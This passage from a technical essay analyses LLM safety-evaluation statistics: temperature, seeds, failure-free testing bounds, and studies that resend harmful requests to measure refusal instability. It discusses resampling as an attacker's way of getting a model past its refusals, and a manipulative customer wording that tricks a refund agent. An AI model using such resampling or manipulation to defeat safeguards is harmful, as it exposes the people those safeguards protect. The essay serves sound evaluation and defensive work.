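Here $v(s)$ is the share of runs that use seed $s$, assuming the software chooses the seed independently of the request. Each ball in the urn now carries a request and a seed.

In the refund example, the random number 0.95 produced a denial at T = 2 but not at T = 1, so the ball for a seed that gives 0.95 is white at T = 1 and black at T = 2. Changing the temperature changes the color of some balls but not how the requests and seeds arrive.

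Under greedy decoding, the seed makes no difference, so $F(x, s)$ is the same for every $s$. Because the weights $v(s)$ add up to 1, the formula reduces to the simpler one for deterministic software. The request still varies for the same reasons as before.

In *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, Ladkin handles a random step differently, by splitting the rest of the program into separate programs, one for each possible result. He notes that the number of cases becomes very large if there are many such steps. A 500-token answer involves 500 draws. Treating the seed as an input avoids this problem because a single starting value fixes every draw.

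Data left in a computer's memory can act as a seed without anyone recording it. Ladkin and Littlewood repeat a story about Linux, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents to seed its random number generator. Someone noticed this and wrote code to clear the memory, and the generator stopped working effectively. They conclude that the usual statistics don't apply to such a system, because it doesn't start from a defined state. In principle, recording the memory's contents as part of the input would solve the problem.

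For a language model, the randomness has to come from outside. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which Google's Gemini models were told to protect four servers by inspecting one of them, choosing each with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate calls, the models' choices were so uneven that an attacker who picked the least-inspected server would have succeeded 96.6% to 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the choices had been even. The strongest models could turn supplied random numbers into the required distribution, but they couldn't produce it unaided.

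### One thousand request types

A larger version of the support agent shows how much of a failure rate comes from the seed and how much from the requests. Suppose customers send 1,000 types of request, all equally common. In each, the agent makes one decisive choice between a good action and a harmful one. At T = 1, the harmful action has a probability of 0.001 in 990 types, 0.3 in eight types and 0.6 in two. (These numbers are invented.)

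For a choice between two options, the softmax formula gives the probability of the harmful one at any other temperature. If it is $q$ at T = 1, then at temperature $T$ it is

$$q_T = \frac{q^{1/T}}{q^{1/T} + (1-q)^{1/T}}$$

At T = 0.5, for example, 0.3 becomes 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), which is about 0.155, and 0.6 becomes about 0.692. The lower temperature makes the harmful action rarer where it was already the less likely option and more common where it was the more likely one. Over 1,000 requests, one of each type, the expected numbers of failures are:

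| Request types | Greedy decoding | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 types with harmful probability 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 30.4 |
| 8 types with harmful probability 0.3 | 0 | 1.24 | 2.40 | 3.2 |
| 2 types with harmful probability 0.6 | 2 | 1.38 | 1.20 | 1.1 |
| All 1,000 types | 2 | 2.63 | 4.59 | 34.6 |
| Failure rate | 0.2% | 0.26% | 0.46% | 3.5% |

The greedy agent draws no random numbers but still has a failure rate of 0.2%, because it always fails on two of the 1,000 types of request and never on the others. For a company that doesn't know which customer will write next, that rate is the probability that the next request will fail. The company could use it to estimate next year's compensation payments, so the figure is meaningful, contrary to the strongest conclusion of the temperature-zero argument.

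The 0.2% failure rate appears only when the tester varies the requests, so running one prompt repeatedly at temperature zero is almost useless for estimating it.

Moving from greedy decoding to T = 1 more than doubles the failure rate here, mainly because of the eight types in which the harmful action was a strong second choice. At T = 2, nearly all the failures come from the 990 types that looked safe. The agent rarely does harm in any one of these types, but together they make up 99% of the traffic.

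Greedy decoding can also give a higher failure rate than sampling. Suppose instead that the harmful action has a probability of 0.001 in 980 types and 0.6 in the other 20. Greedy decoding now fails on all 20, so its failure rate is 2%. At T = 1, the agent picks the good action 40% of the time in those 20 types, so the overall rate falls to 1.3%. The rate is 1.4% at T = 0.5 and 4.1% at T = 2, so the greedy rate is neither a lower nor an upper limit on the sampled rates.

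The greedy rate counts the types in which the harmful action is the most probable one, whereas the T = 1 rate averages the harmful action's probability over all types. Which rate to compare with a company's tolerance depends on how the company will run the agent. If the company has accepted one failure in 100 requests, the second agent is over the limit at all of these settings, and it would fail more often with the randomness removed than at T = 1.

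### How much failure-free testing can establish

In practice, nobody has a complete list of request types or knows the probabilities. A tester draws requests from the expected profile, runs the agent and counts failures. If there are none, the true rate may still be above zero. With a failure probability of $p$ and $n$ independent requests, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1 - p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest $p$ that the test can't reasonably exclude:

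$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 requests without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Claiming a rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence requires about 3,000 failure-free requests, and below one in a million requires about three million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure raises the 95% bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

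A tester who sends 1,000 randomly drawn requests to the greedy agent with two failing types has about a 14% chance of missing both types. Using the rule, the tester would then claim a failure rate below 0.3%, which is true because the actual rate is 0.2%. The tester would be wrong to claim that the agent never fails.

Engineers needed about 46,000 demands without a failure to show with 99% confidence that the reactor protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had a failure probability below one in 10,000. They ran a statistical test of that size only after the software was licensed. The earlier tests didn't represent real demands closely enough for engineers to calculate the probability directly. According to Littlewood, the experts who weighed all the evidence accepted a claim of one in 1,000 instead of the original target of one in 10,000. A new review of the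 whole plant's safety case showed that one in 1,000 was good enough.

Past success also supports weaker forecasts than people tend to expect. Littlewood reports that software that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of running for another period of the same length without failing. The same result follows for separate requests if every failure probability from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand. After $n$ successes, the chance of $n$ more is $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, which is close to one half when $n$ is large. An assessor with good independent reasons to trust the software could be more optimistic.

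Any repair weakens the evidence because it may introduce a new fault. For critical systems, Littlewood recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and restarting the count. Retraining a language model changes far more than a typical software repair does, so a careful tester would presumably restart the count after retraining too.

The bound also holds only if the trials counted are independent. The program that fails on 29 February ran for 1,460 days without a fault. If each day counts as one trial, the rule gives a bound of 0.21% of days, and the true rate, one day in 1,461 or 0.07%, is below it. If each hour counts as a trial, the bound falls to 0.009% of hours. But the program is wrong for all 24 hours of 29 February, so its true rate is still 0.07%, about eight times the bound. The program fails for every hour of a day or for none, so counting the hours as separate trials greatly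 overstates the evidence.

Repeated samples of the same request create the same problem. Suppose a tester picks 100 requests at random and runs each with ten seeds, for 1,000 runs in total. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same request, and each request has $m$ runs, the test gives about as much information as this many independent requests:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

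For the agent with 20 risky types, the correlation at T = 1 is about 0.55, so the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 170 independent requests. Under greedy decoding with steady arithmetic, the correlation is 1, and the runs give exactly as much information as 100 requests, because repeating a request adds none. To estimate the overall failure rate on a limited budget, a tester should usually add requests before adding seeds.

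### The same model with different users

A bound from testing applies to the people whose requests the test represents. Two companies could run the same greedy agent with the same settings and have failure rates of 0.2% and 5%, because the two failing request types make up those shares of their traffic. Littlewood noted that an operating system's reliability can also differ greatly from one site to another.

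Zhao argues from this that, in general, reliability is a property of a service and its users together. His evidence includes an evaluation of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. The weighted average is 87.3% for a user whose work is 90% like the first test and 58.8% for one whose work is 90% like the second. The task mixes were assumed, not measured, so the evaluation shows how much the mix can matter but not what any real user would experience.

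Users can also phrase the same task differently. A language model may not treat two wordings of a request as equivalent, the way a calculator that ignores spaces treats "17+25" and "17 + 25" as the same sum. Zhao cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the format without changing the meaning shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. The "request types" in the worked example hide this variation. A realistic profile would need to include how often customers use each wording, and a test with one tidy version of each request could miss most of the failures.

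Testers who search for failures deliberately concentrate on strange and difficult requests. This helps them find faults, but it is a poor way to estimate how often ordinary users will meet them. In an old study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2 failures a year.

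A tester can combine the two purposes by correcting for the selection. Suppose half of the test requests come from a suspicious group that makes up only 1% of real traffic. If 10% of the suspicious requests fail and none of the others do, the raw failure rate is 5%. Weighting each group by its share of real traffic gives an estimate of 0.1%. The correction works only if the tester knows how common the suspicious requests are in real traffic.

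Zhao also gives an example of a testable claim. A company would approve a customer-support model for billing disputes only if the 95% upper bound on its serious failure rate is below 2.5% per conversation. By the 3/n rule, about 120 independent conversations without a serious failure would be enough. The claim would cover a named group of customers and one version of the service, including its decoding settings, and the company would have to reassess it if any of these changed.

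## What repeated runs at different temperatures have measured

In tests of real models, most of them small, a higher temperature makes the answer to any one request much less predictable, but it usually changes the average failure rate by only a few percentage points, sometimes downwards. This differs from the invented examples so far, where raising the temperature could multiply the failure rate several times over.

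### The same harmful requests, twenty times each

In *The Instability of Safety* (December 2025, revised October 2026), Larsen gave four open models 876 harmful requests that they should refuse, taken from two public test collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. The requests are direct, with no trick to get around a refusal. The models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

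Each model answered every request at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) with five seeds at each, which makes 20 answers per request and 70,080 in total. Larsen switched off top-k and top-p, so only the temperature reshaped the probabilities. Another language model, the judge, then labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed at least once across the five seeds:

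| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the share more than quadrupled between T = 0 and T = 1. Much of the rise had happened by T = 0.3, so a tester can't treat a low temperature as practically the same as zero.

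These percentages make the answers seem less consistent than they were, because a request counts as changed if even one of its five answers differs. On average, the most common label covered 97.7% of a request's five answers at T = 0 and 94.2% at T = 1.

The share of requests whose label changes also depends on the number of runs. Suppose a model refuses a request 95% of the time and complies otherwise. Five runs have about a 23% chance of including both a refusal and a compliance, and 20 runs have about a 64% chance. Comparing these shares between studies therefore requires knowing how many times each study ran each request.

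### Stability and the average failure rate

A model can be stable without being safe. Suppose one model always complies with five out of 100 requests and always refuses the rest, so its compliance rate is 5% and its labels never change between runs. A second model complies half the time with ten of the requests and always refuses the other 90. Its compliance rate is also 5%, but the labels of about nine requests will change across five runs. A company that pays for the damage from each failure would expect to pay the same amount for either model.

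In Larsen's study, answers were least stable at T = 1, but full compliance was also lowest there, at 3.0%. That figure appears to cover all four models together. By the paper's other totals, full compliance was about 6% across all temperatures, so it must have averaged about 7% at the three lower settings.

Larsen warns that the drop may not mean safer behaviour, since text sampled at a high temperature can be too incoherent to help anyone. The drop may also occur because the model sometimes refuses a request under sampling that it always complies with under greedy decoding, much as the support agent with 20 risky request types sometimes picked the good action at T = 1. The study doesn't separate the two explanations. The difference matters to a company because an incoherent answer is another kind of failure and a refusal isn't.

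Averaged across the models, 24.9% of requests changed label over all 20 answers. Many of these changed only between refusal and partial compliance, so counting partial compliance as refusal reduces the figure to 11.4%. Counting it as full compliance reduces the figure to 17.8%.

The changes were also concentrated in requests about copyrighted material. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. These figures are rough, since the categories add up to slightly more unstable requests than the paper reports in total for Llama 3.1 8B. But the compliance rate was 45.9% for copyright requests, against 5.9% for all requests to Llama 3.1 8B, so copyright requests may account for most of that model's full compliance. Reproducing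 a copyrighted passage is a failure, but it is much less dangerous than complying with many of the other requests in these collections.

### Why labels changed at temperature zero

The seed has no effect under greedy decoding, so Larsen's five seeds at T = 0 repeat the same request five times. The labels still changed for 4.9% to 12.0% of requests. The remaining explanations are rounding errors on the server, which can change the text, and the judge, which can label the same text differently.

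Larsen partly separated variation in the judge's labels from variation in the model's answers by looking at requests for which all five greedy answers were byte-identical. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical answers to 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to 17.6%. Any change of label among these requests must come from the judge. The label changed for one of Llama's 643 such requests and for nine of Qwen's 154 (5.8%).

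Qwen's labels changed for 81 requests at T = 0, and the judge alone caused at least nine of those changes, and probably more. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would produce about 51 changes even if the five texts never differed. That estimate is very rough because it is based on nine cases. The same calculation for Llama gives one or two changes out of about 45. Identical answers may well be the easiest to label, so the judge could be less consistent on answers that differ. Even so, most of Llama's 5.1% probably reflects real differences between the texts.

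Larsen ran the judge in these comparisons, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, at its default temperature of 1, so the judge's verdicts were also sampled.

A greedy judge would probably vary less, but it could still be consistently wrong. Larsen also used Llama 3.1 70B with greedy decoding to label the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its labels matched Claude's 89.1% of the time. The Llama judge labeled 5.6% of the answers as fully compliant, while Claude labeled 8.3% of the same answers that way, a difference of 2.7 percentage points.

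Larsen concludes that one run per request is enough at T = 0. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single label matched the majority of five labels 98.7% of the time at T = 0 and 90.3% of the time at T = 1. Both figures are inflated because each single label also counts towards the majority. Using one run at T = 0 is reasonable for testing a product that will use greedy decoding. For a product that samples, a greedy run is a poor substitute for sampled runs, because repeating the greedy answer doesn't show how probable the other answers are.

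### How far the average moves

Broadwater (2026) measured average failure rates in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, using a method adapted from stress tests of electronics. In those tests, engineers run components under heat or vibration so that weak ones fail sooner. For a language model, the stress is a higher sampling temperature.

In a calibration run, Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, repeatedly answered a set of safety-related requests. It failed 5.5% of the time at T = 0, 6.8% at T = 0.7 and 7.6% at T = 1. The failure rate at T = 0 was therefore almost three-quarters of the rate at T = 1. The differences are small, but under a 6% tolerance the model would pass at T = 0 and fail at T = 0.7. Broadwater doesn't give the number of requests for this run, so the precision of the rates is unknown.

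The second phase tested Gemma 3N E4B again, along with Qwen 2.5 7B and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the open GPT-OSS-20B. Each model answered 90 requests, five from each of 18 categories such as fraud and privacy violations. It answered each request 100 times at T = 0, 50 times at T = 0.5 and 20 times at T = 0.8. GPT-4o mini, using greedy decoding, labelled the answers, and any answer that wasn't both safe and coherent counted as a failure. The failure rate hardly changed with temperature for three of the models, but for GPT-OSS-20B it fell from about 8% at T = 0 to about 3% at T = 0.8.

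The fall may have occurred because greedy decoding can trap reasoning models such as GPT-OSS-20B in loops that sampling escapes. At T = 0, 6.1% of the model's answers were labeled gibberish, which includes repetitive nonsense and text that breaks off, and only 1.3% were labeled harmful. Broadwater doesn't test this explanation. If it is right, most of the improvement at higher temperatures did not come from refusing more harmful requests.

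The choice of requests mattered more than the temperature. At T = 0, Gemma 3N E4B failed 5.5% of the time in the calibration run but 19.5% of the time in the second phase, which used different requests. That 14-point gap is almost seven times the 2.1-point gap between T = 0 and T = 1. The definition of failure also mattered. Only 5.4% of the answers in the second phase were harmful, and another 14.1% counted as failures because they didn't explicitly refuse, even if they gave no direct help.

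Broadwater's companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), instead puts the number of requests in the second phase at about 225 and reports that failures rose with temperature. Five requests from each of 18 categories make 90, and running each 100 times gives the 9,000 answers per model that the other paper reports at T = 0. That paper's account therefore seems more reliable, including its mostly flat temperature results.

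Both papers conclude that tests with only a few runs understate the risk. Such tests do understate the share of requests that fail at least once, which can only grow as the tester adds runs. But the average failure rate has the same expected value after one run per request as after 100, because the hundredth run is as likely to fail as the first.

Two of Broadwater's tests of Gemma 3N E4B at T = 0 gave puzzlingly different results. With three runs per request, the model scored 0.978 on a scale that gives 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for a missing refusal and 0 for anything worse. The labels from 100 runs of the same requests imply a score of about 0.88. Extra runs alone are very unlikely to cause such a drop, so something else presumably differed between the tests, such as how the judge applied the scale.

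### Evidence from larger models

Larsen cautions that models with 70 billion parameters or more may behave differently. Some evidence about size comes from tests of accuracy. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked open models multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, ten times each at three temperatures. They called a model consistent on a question if at least nine of its ten answers were the same.

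| Model | Accuracy, T = 0.3 | Accuracy, T = 1 | Consistent, T = 0.3 | Consistent, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 64.5% | 61.6% | 79% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 82.6% | 82.3% | 96% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 98% | 94% |

As in Larsen's study, stability fell much more than the average changed. The two larger models were far more stable than the small one. But most of these answers were at most three tokens long, so random choices had little chance to compound, and results on a test of general knowledge may not predict refusals well.

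Temperature's small effect on accuracy seems to depend on instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions rather than just continue a text. Without this tuning, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 59.0% at T = 0.3 to 42.8% at T = 1. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) found a similar contrast on 240 arithmetic problems. Two instruction-tuned models stayed within one percentage point of their greedy accuracy up to T = 1, while a model without the tuning fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. Instruction tuning may concentrate probability on fewer tokens, which would reduce the effect of temperature.

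Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the strongest closed models of late 2026, because they can't change the temperature.

### At least one failure in several tries

An attacker who can resend a request cares less about the average failure rate than about the chance of succeeding at least once. If each answer to a request fails with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that all $k$ answers are safe is $(1-q)^k$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

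$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

With $q$ at 1%, this comes to about 15% for 16 tries and 63% for 100.

The formula isn't useful under greedy decoding because the tries aren't independent. If the server's arithmetic is deterministic and the first answer is safe, all the others are too. For any one request, $q$ is then either 0 or 1, and so is the result of the formula.

The formula gives the wrong answer when $q$ is an average over many requests. Suppose 5% of requests fail under greedy decoding. An attacker who picks one request at random and sends it ten times has a 5% chance of success, but the formula with $q$ at 5% gives 40%. To do better than 5%, the attacker has to change the request, and different wordings of the same request may well succeed or fail together.

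Using an average failure rate causes the same error with sampling. Suppose 5% of requests fail with probability 0.6 and the rest never fail, so the average failure rate is 3%. Setting $q$ to that average, the formula gives a 26% chance of at least one failure in ten tries at the same request. The true chance for a randomly chosen request is just under 5%, because repeated tries can produce a failure only if the request is one of the risky ones. A tester has to apply the formula to each request separately and then average the results.

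Larsen estimated how many tries an attacker would need. Four models and 876 requests make 3,504 model-request pairs, and in 454 of them (13%) at least one of 20 answers complied in full. For those pairs, the median expected number of tries was two. That median excludes the 87% of pairs with no full compliance, so it doesn't show that resending a request is usually an easy attack. In about half of the 454 pairs, the model complied at least half the time, so many of those requests would probably succeed against greedy decoding too.

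### The claim that greedy tests hide risk

*Stochastic CHAOS* makes the stronger claim that greedy tests miss most of the risk in well-trained models. For Llama 3.1 8B, 6% of harmful requests succeed when the model gives one greedy answer, and 32% succeed at least once in eight sampled answers. For a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the shares are 3% and 28%. The paper concludes that a greedy test misses 81% of the first model's risk and 89% of the second's.

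This comparison changes both the decoding method and the number of tries, so it doesn't show how the failure rate per answer changes when a company switches from greedy decoding to sampling. The published figures fit two different cases. If every sampled answer from Llama 3.1 8B had a 4.7% chance of being harmful, whatever the request, eight tries would produce at least one harmful answer for 32% of requests, but a single sampled answer would be harmful less often than the greedy one. If instead 32% of requests always produced a harmful answer under sampling and the rest never did, a single sampled answer would be harmful 32% of the time.

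The paper also argues that the illusion of safety grows as models become more capable. But the gap between the greedy rate and the eight-try rate barely changes across the five models with the lowest greedy rates, staying between 25 and 27 percentage points. The share of the risk that greedy decoding misses rises mainly because the eight-try rate falls from 55% to 28% across those models. The models with the largest missed share are therefore also the safest of the five under sampling.

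The evidence behind these figures is weak. The caption to the results refers to "our simulations", and the paper gives neither the number of requests nor the name of the judge. In every row, the eight-try rate equals the greedy rate plus the share of requests that failed only under sampling. This requires every request that failed under greedy decoding to have also failed at least once in eight samples, and real measurements would probably include some exceptions.

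The paper adds a case study of one request, chosen because its greedy answer was safe. Three of its 16 answers were harmful, so the paper estimates that each answer has a 19% chance of being harmful, and that the chance of at least one harmful answer in 16 tries is above 95%. But three in 16 is compatible with a probability from about 4% to 46% per answer. At 4%, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 16 tries would be about 48%.

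A request with a safe greedy answer can still have probable harmful answers. Larsen's results are better evidence that such requests exist, since far more requests received mixed labels at T = 1 than at T = 0. But they don't support the claim that greedy tests understate the average failure rate, because full compliance was lowest at T = 1.

### What more runs cannot buy

Testing new requests usually reduces the standard error of an estimated average failure rate more than running the same requests again, because repeated runs of a request are correlated.

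Take the population in which 5% of requests fail with probability 0.6 and the rest never fail, so the true rate is 3%. A tester draws $n$ requests at random, runs each one $m$ times and averages the results. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m}{n}}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$, the variance in failure probability between requests, is 0.05 × 0.6² − 0.03² = 0.0171. The variance between runs of the same request, $\sigma_w^2$, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the risky requests and zero for the others, so it averages 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012. Adding requests reduces the effect of both variances on the estimate, but adding runs per request reduces only the effect of $\sigma_w^2$.

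| Requests | Runs per request | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.17 |

Running each of 100 requests 100 times instead of once increases the total from 100 runs to 10,000 but cuts the standard error only from 1.7 to 1.3 percentage points. Even unlimited runs per request would leave it at 1.3. Running 10,000 different requests once each would cut it to 0.17.

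A sample of 100 requests contains five risky ones on average, give or take about two. More runs bring the estimate closer to 1.8% if the tester draws three risky requests, or to 4.8% if the tester draws eight. In both cases, the tester learns more about those 100 requests but not about the rest of the population.

The same limit applies to Broadwater's figure of 19.5% for Gemma 3N E4B at T = 0. If the 9,000 answers behind it were independent, the standard error would be about 0.4 percentage points, but they come from only 90 requests. If each request nearly always received the same label under greedy decoding, the standard error would be close to 4.2 points. Broadwater's temperature comparison accounts for this by calculating margins of error over requests instead of individual answers.

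Extra runs are much more useful for comparing two settings on the same requests, because an unlucky choice of requests affects both results in nearly the same way. In the example, if each risky request involves a single choice between two actions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the failure probability of those requests from 0.6 to about 0.69 and the overall rate by 0.46 percentage points. With 100 requests and one run at each temperature, the standard error of the difference in overall rates is 1.5 points, far too large to detect the change. With 100 runs at each temperature, it falls to 0.25 points.

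## Whether the hazard belongs to the model or to the configured system

Failure rates change with temperature, though the changes in real models have usually been small. Premise 4 is that anything that changes while the weights stay the same is not a property of the model, so even a small change would disqualify the failure rate. Premise 5 is that we need a figure that describes the model's underlying hazard instead.

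### Properties that depend on conditions

A steel bar that breaks under a load of 100 kilonewtons at room temperature may break under about half that load at 600 °C. By the rule in premise 4, the breaking load isn't a property of the bar, because it changes while the bar stays the same. Engineers avoid this problem by stating the temperature along with the load, and a designer worried about fire uses the figure for a hot bar.

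Premise 4 also excludes more than its supporters probably want. A model's scores change with the context while the weights stay the same, so the premise, taken literally, means that not even the scores are a property of the model. A supporter could reply that the scores *for a given context* belong to the model because the weights determine them. But the weights also determine the probability of failure for a given context at a given temperature, and it's hard to see why a tester may specify the context but not the temperature.

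The result depends on the weights whether we change the context, which goes into the model, or the temperature, which is applied afterwards in the softmax. The supporter could still object that the two enter at different points, but that difference only describes where the calculation happens.

### What the weights fix

With steady arithmetic, the weights fix the score of every token in every context. The softmax then gives the log-odds of two tokens, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

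$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{T}$$

The numerator comes from the weights and the context, and the denominator from the settings.

The full set of next-token probabilities at one temperature determines the set at any other. Squaring each probability and rescaling them to add up to 1 converts the set at T = 1 to the set at T = 0.5. For example, 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9% become 86.9%, 8.7%, 4.3% and 0.1%, the same figures that the softmax gives directly.

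This doesn't work for whole texts. Each token changes the context for the next one, and every context has its own scores. Suppose three agents each have a 10% chance of wrongly denying the same refund at T = 1, for different reasons:

- The one-step agent chooses between a refund and a denial with a single token, and the denial has a probability of 10%.
- The two-step agent first decides whether to look up the order, and skips the lookup 20% of the time. It practically never denies the refund after a lookup, but it does so half the time without one.
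- The four-step agent denies the refund only if it writes one particular series of four tokens. Each has a probability of 56.2%, and the only alternative at each step leads to a refund.

| Agent | Greedy decoding | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 0% | 1.2% | 10% | 25% |
| Two-step | 0% | 2.9% | 10% | 16.7% |
| Four-step | 100% | 15.0% | 10% | 8.0% |

A tester who only counted denials at T = 1 couldn't tell the agents apart, but under greedy decoding two of them are safe for this request and the four-step agent fails every time.

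Still, for this request, each agent's scores determine its whole row. A deployer who changes the temperature moves to another column of the same row. Premise 4 may rule out any single rate as a property of the model, but the whole row passes the premise's test as long as the prompt and request stay the same.

### What greedy decoding leaves in place

Greedy decoding never chooses a lower-ranked harmful token, but it doesn't change that token's score. In the refund example, a denial scores −1.0 and a lookup scores 2.5 at every setting. Another model might score the denial at 2.4 and the other three actions the same as before. Under greedy decoding, both models look up the order every time, so a tester sees no difference between them.

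The two models are not equally safe, however. If a slightly different wording of the request raises the denial's score by 0.2, the second model's greedy answer becomes a denial. In the first model, the score would have to rise by more than 3.5. Sampling at T = 1 reveals this difference without any rewording, since the second model denies the refund 37% of the time and the first 1.9%. The weights determine how close each model is to denying this request, and here the sampled rate is better evidence of that than the greedy result, even though the rate also depends on the temperature.

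### What premise 4 gets right

Engineers can quote a bar's strength at room temperature because they have agreed on that as a standard condition, but there is no agreed standard for language models. T = 1 is a natural candidate because, as Aboulalaâ notes, a language model's basic training fits its probabilities at that temperature. But that standard would be of little use to a company that runs its agent at T = 0.5.

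Testers also cannot always rank two models by failure rate without choosing a temperature. The one-step agent is safer than the two-step agent at T = 0.5 and more dangerous at T = 2. So premise 4 is right that no single failure rate belongs to the model.

### Three candidates for the model's rate

A developer could publish the failure rate at the deployed setting, the worst rate over all permitted settings, or a curve showing how the rate varies with the setting.

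A company needs the failure rate at its deployed setting to predict its own failures. This rate is the easiest to measure, but it also goes out of date most easily. If an administrator raises the refund agent's temperature, the old test no longer applies. A developer with thousands of customers can't measure this rate for each of them.

The worst rate remains an upper bound after such changes, as long as the deployer stays within the permitted range. This suits a developer that doesn't know how its customers will run the model, but the worst rate may mostly reflect a setting that nobody uses. As the temperature rises without limit, the four actions in the original example become equally likely, so the denial rate approaches 25%. A developer that publishes its weights can't stop anyone from using such a temperature, so it has to declare a range and limit its claim to that range.

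Testing only the highest temperature can also miss the worst rate, since the four-step agent fails most often under greedy decoding. But taking the highest of several measured rates overstates the true worst rate on average. If the true rate is 1% at each of five temperatures and a tester sends 1,000 fresh requests at each, the highest measured rate will average about 1.4% by chance alone.

Reporting the whole curve of failure rate against temperature leaves out the least information. Deployers can look up the rate for their own temperature, and researchers can see where the ranking of two models reverses. But other settings matter too, and testing five temperatures, three values of top-p and five levels of reasoning effort means testing 75 combinations. At 3,000 requests each, enough to support an upper bound of one in 1,000 if none fails, that takes 225,000 runs. Testers also can't compare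 a curve with a numeric limit until somebody picks a point on it.

A tester who has the weights can avoid some of those runs by reusing texts sampled at one temperature to estimate the failure rate at another. The recorded scores give each text's probability at both temperatures, and the tester weights the text by its probability at the new temperature divided by its probability at the original one. For the two-step agent, the text that leads to a denial has a probability of 10% at T = 1 and 2.9% at T = 0.5, so each denial observed at T = 1 counts as 0.29 of a denial at T = 0.5. For long answers, the ratios multiply over hundreds of tokens until a few texts dominate the estimate, so the method works best between nearby temperatures.

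For a company running its own agent, the failure rate at the deployed settings seems the right choice, with a rule that anyone who changes the settings must repeat the test. For published weights, the highest failure rate over a declared range of settings is more useful.

When a provider allows only one temperature, the deployed rate is also the worst rate across temperatures. Claude Opus 4.7 has this restriction, but its customers can still adjust other settings, including effort level. The technology site All Things How reports that the model follows instructions more literally than earlier Claude models, particularly at lower effort levels. A developer would still have to test several effort levels to find the worst rate.

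### Decoding as one more thing to constrain

Premise 5 assumes that the hazard belongs to the model. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system, so the model can only contribute to one. For example, Carlucci and colleagues list a hazard in which the safeguards around a deployed model don't match its actual capabilities or level of autonomy. An engineer could remove that hazard by strengthening the safeguards, without changing the weights or the temperature.

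Suppose a shop's agent ends every conversation by choosing one of two tokens, one that issues a refund and one that withholds it. Before any money leaves the shop, a separate program checks the payment against the order record and the refund policy.

The losses are customers not getting money they are owed and the shop paying out money it doesn't owe. The hazards are the states that lead to these losses, in which the system withholds an owed refund or pays one that isn't owed. Mylius inverts hazards to get constraints, which here are that the system must not withhold an owed refund and must not pay one that isn't owed. Carlucci and colleagues add constraints for what should happen if prevention fails. For example, the shop could require staff to pay a wrongly withheld refund within five days of a complaint.

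An analyst then goes through the ways an action can be unsafe. For issuing a refund, these are:

| How the action can be unsafe | In the refund system |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't take it | The shop owes a refund and the agent withholds it |
| The agent takes it | The agent issues a refund that the shop doesn't owe |
| The agent takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent issues a refund before looking up the order |
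| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | Not applicable to a single payment |

The top row shows a flaw in the design. The check runs only when the agent tries to make a payment, so it never examines a withheld refund. The shop needs a second check that reviews every conversation in which the agent withheld a refund.

Now suppose that 1,000 customers write in. The shop owes refunds to 600 of them, and for these the agent's score for issuing is 4 points above its score for withholding. For another 380, who are owed nothing, withholding leads by 4 points. The remaining 20 are also owed nothing, but they have found a manipulative wording that puts issuing ahead by 1 point. Each check corrects 95% of the errors it can see and never reverses a correct decision. (All these numbers are invented.) The expected numbers of errors are:

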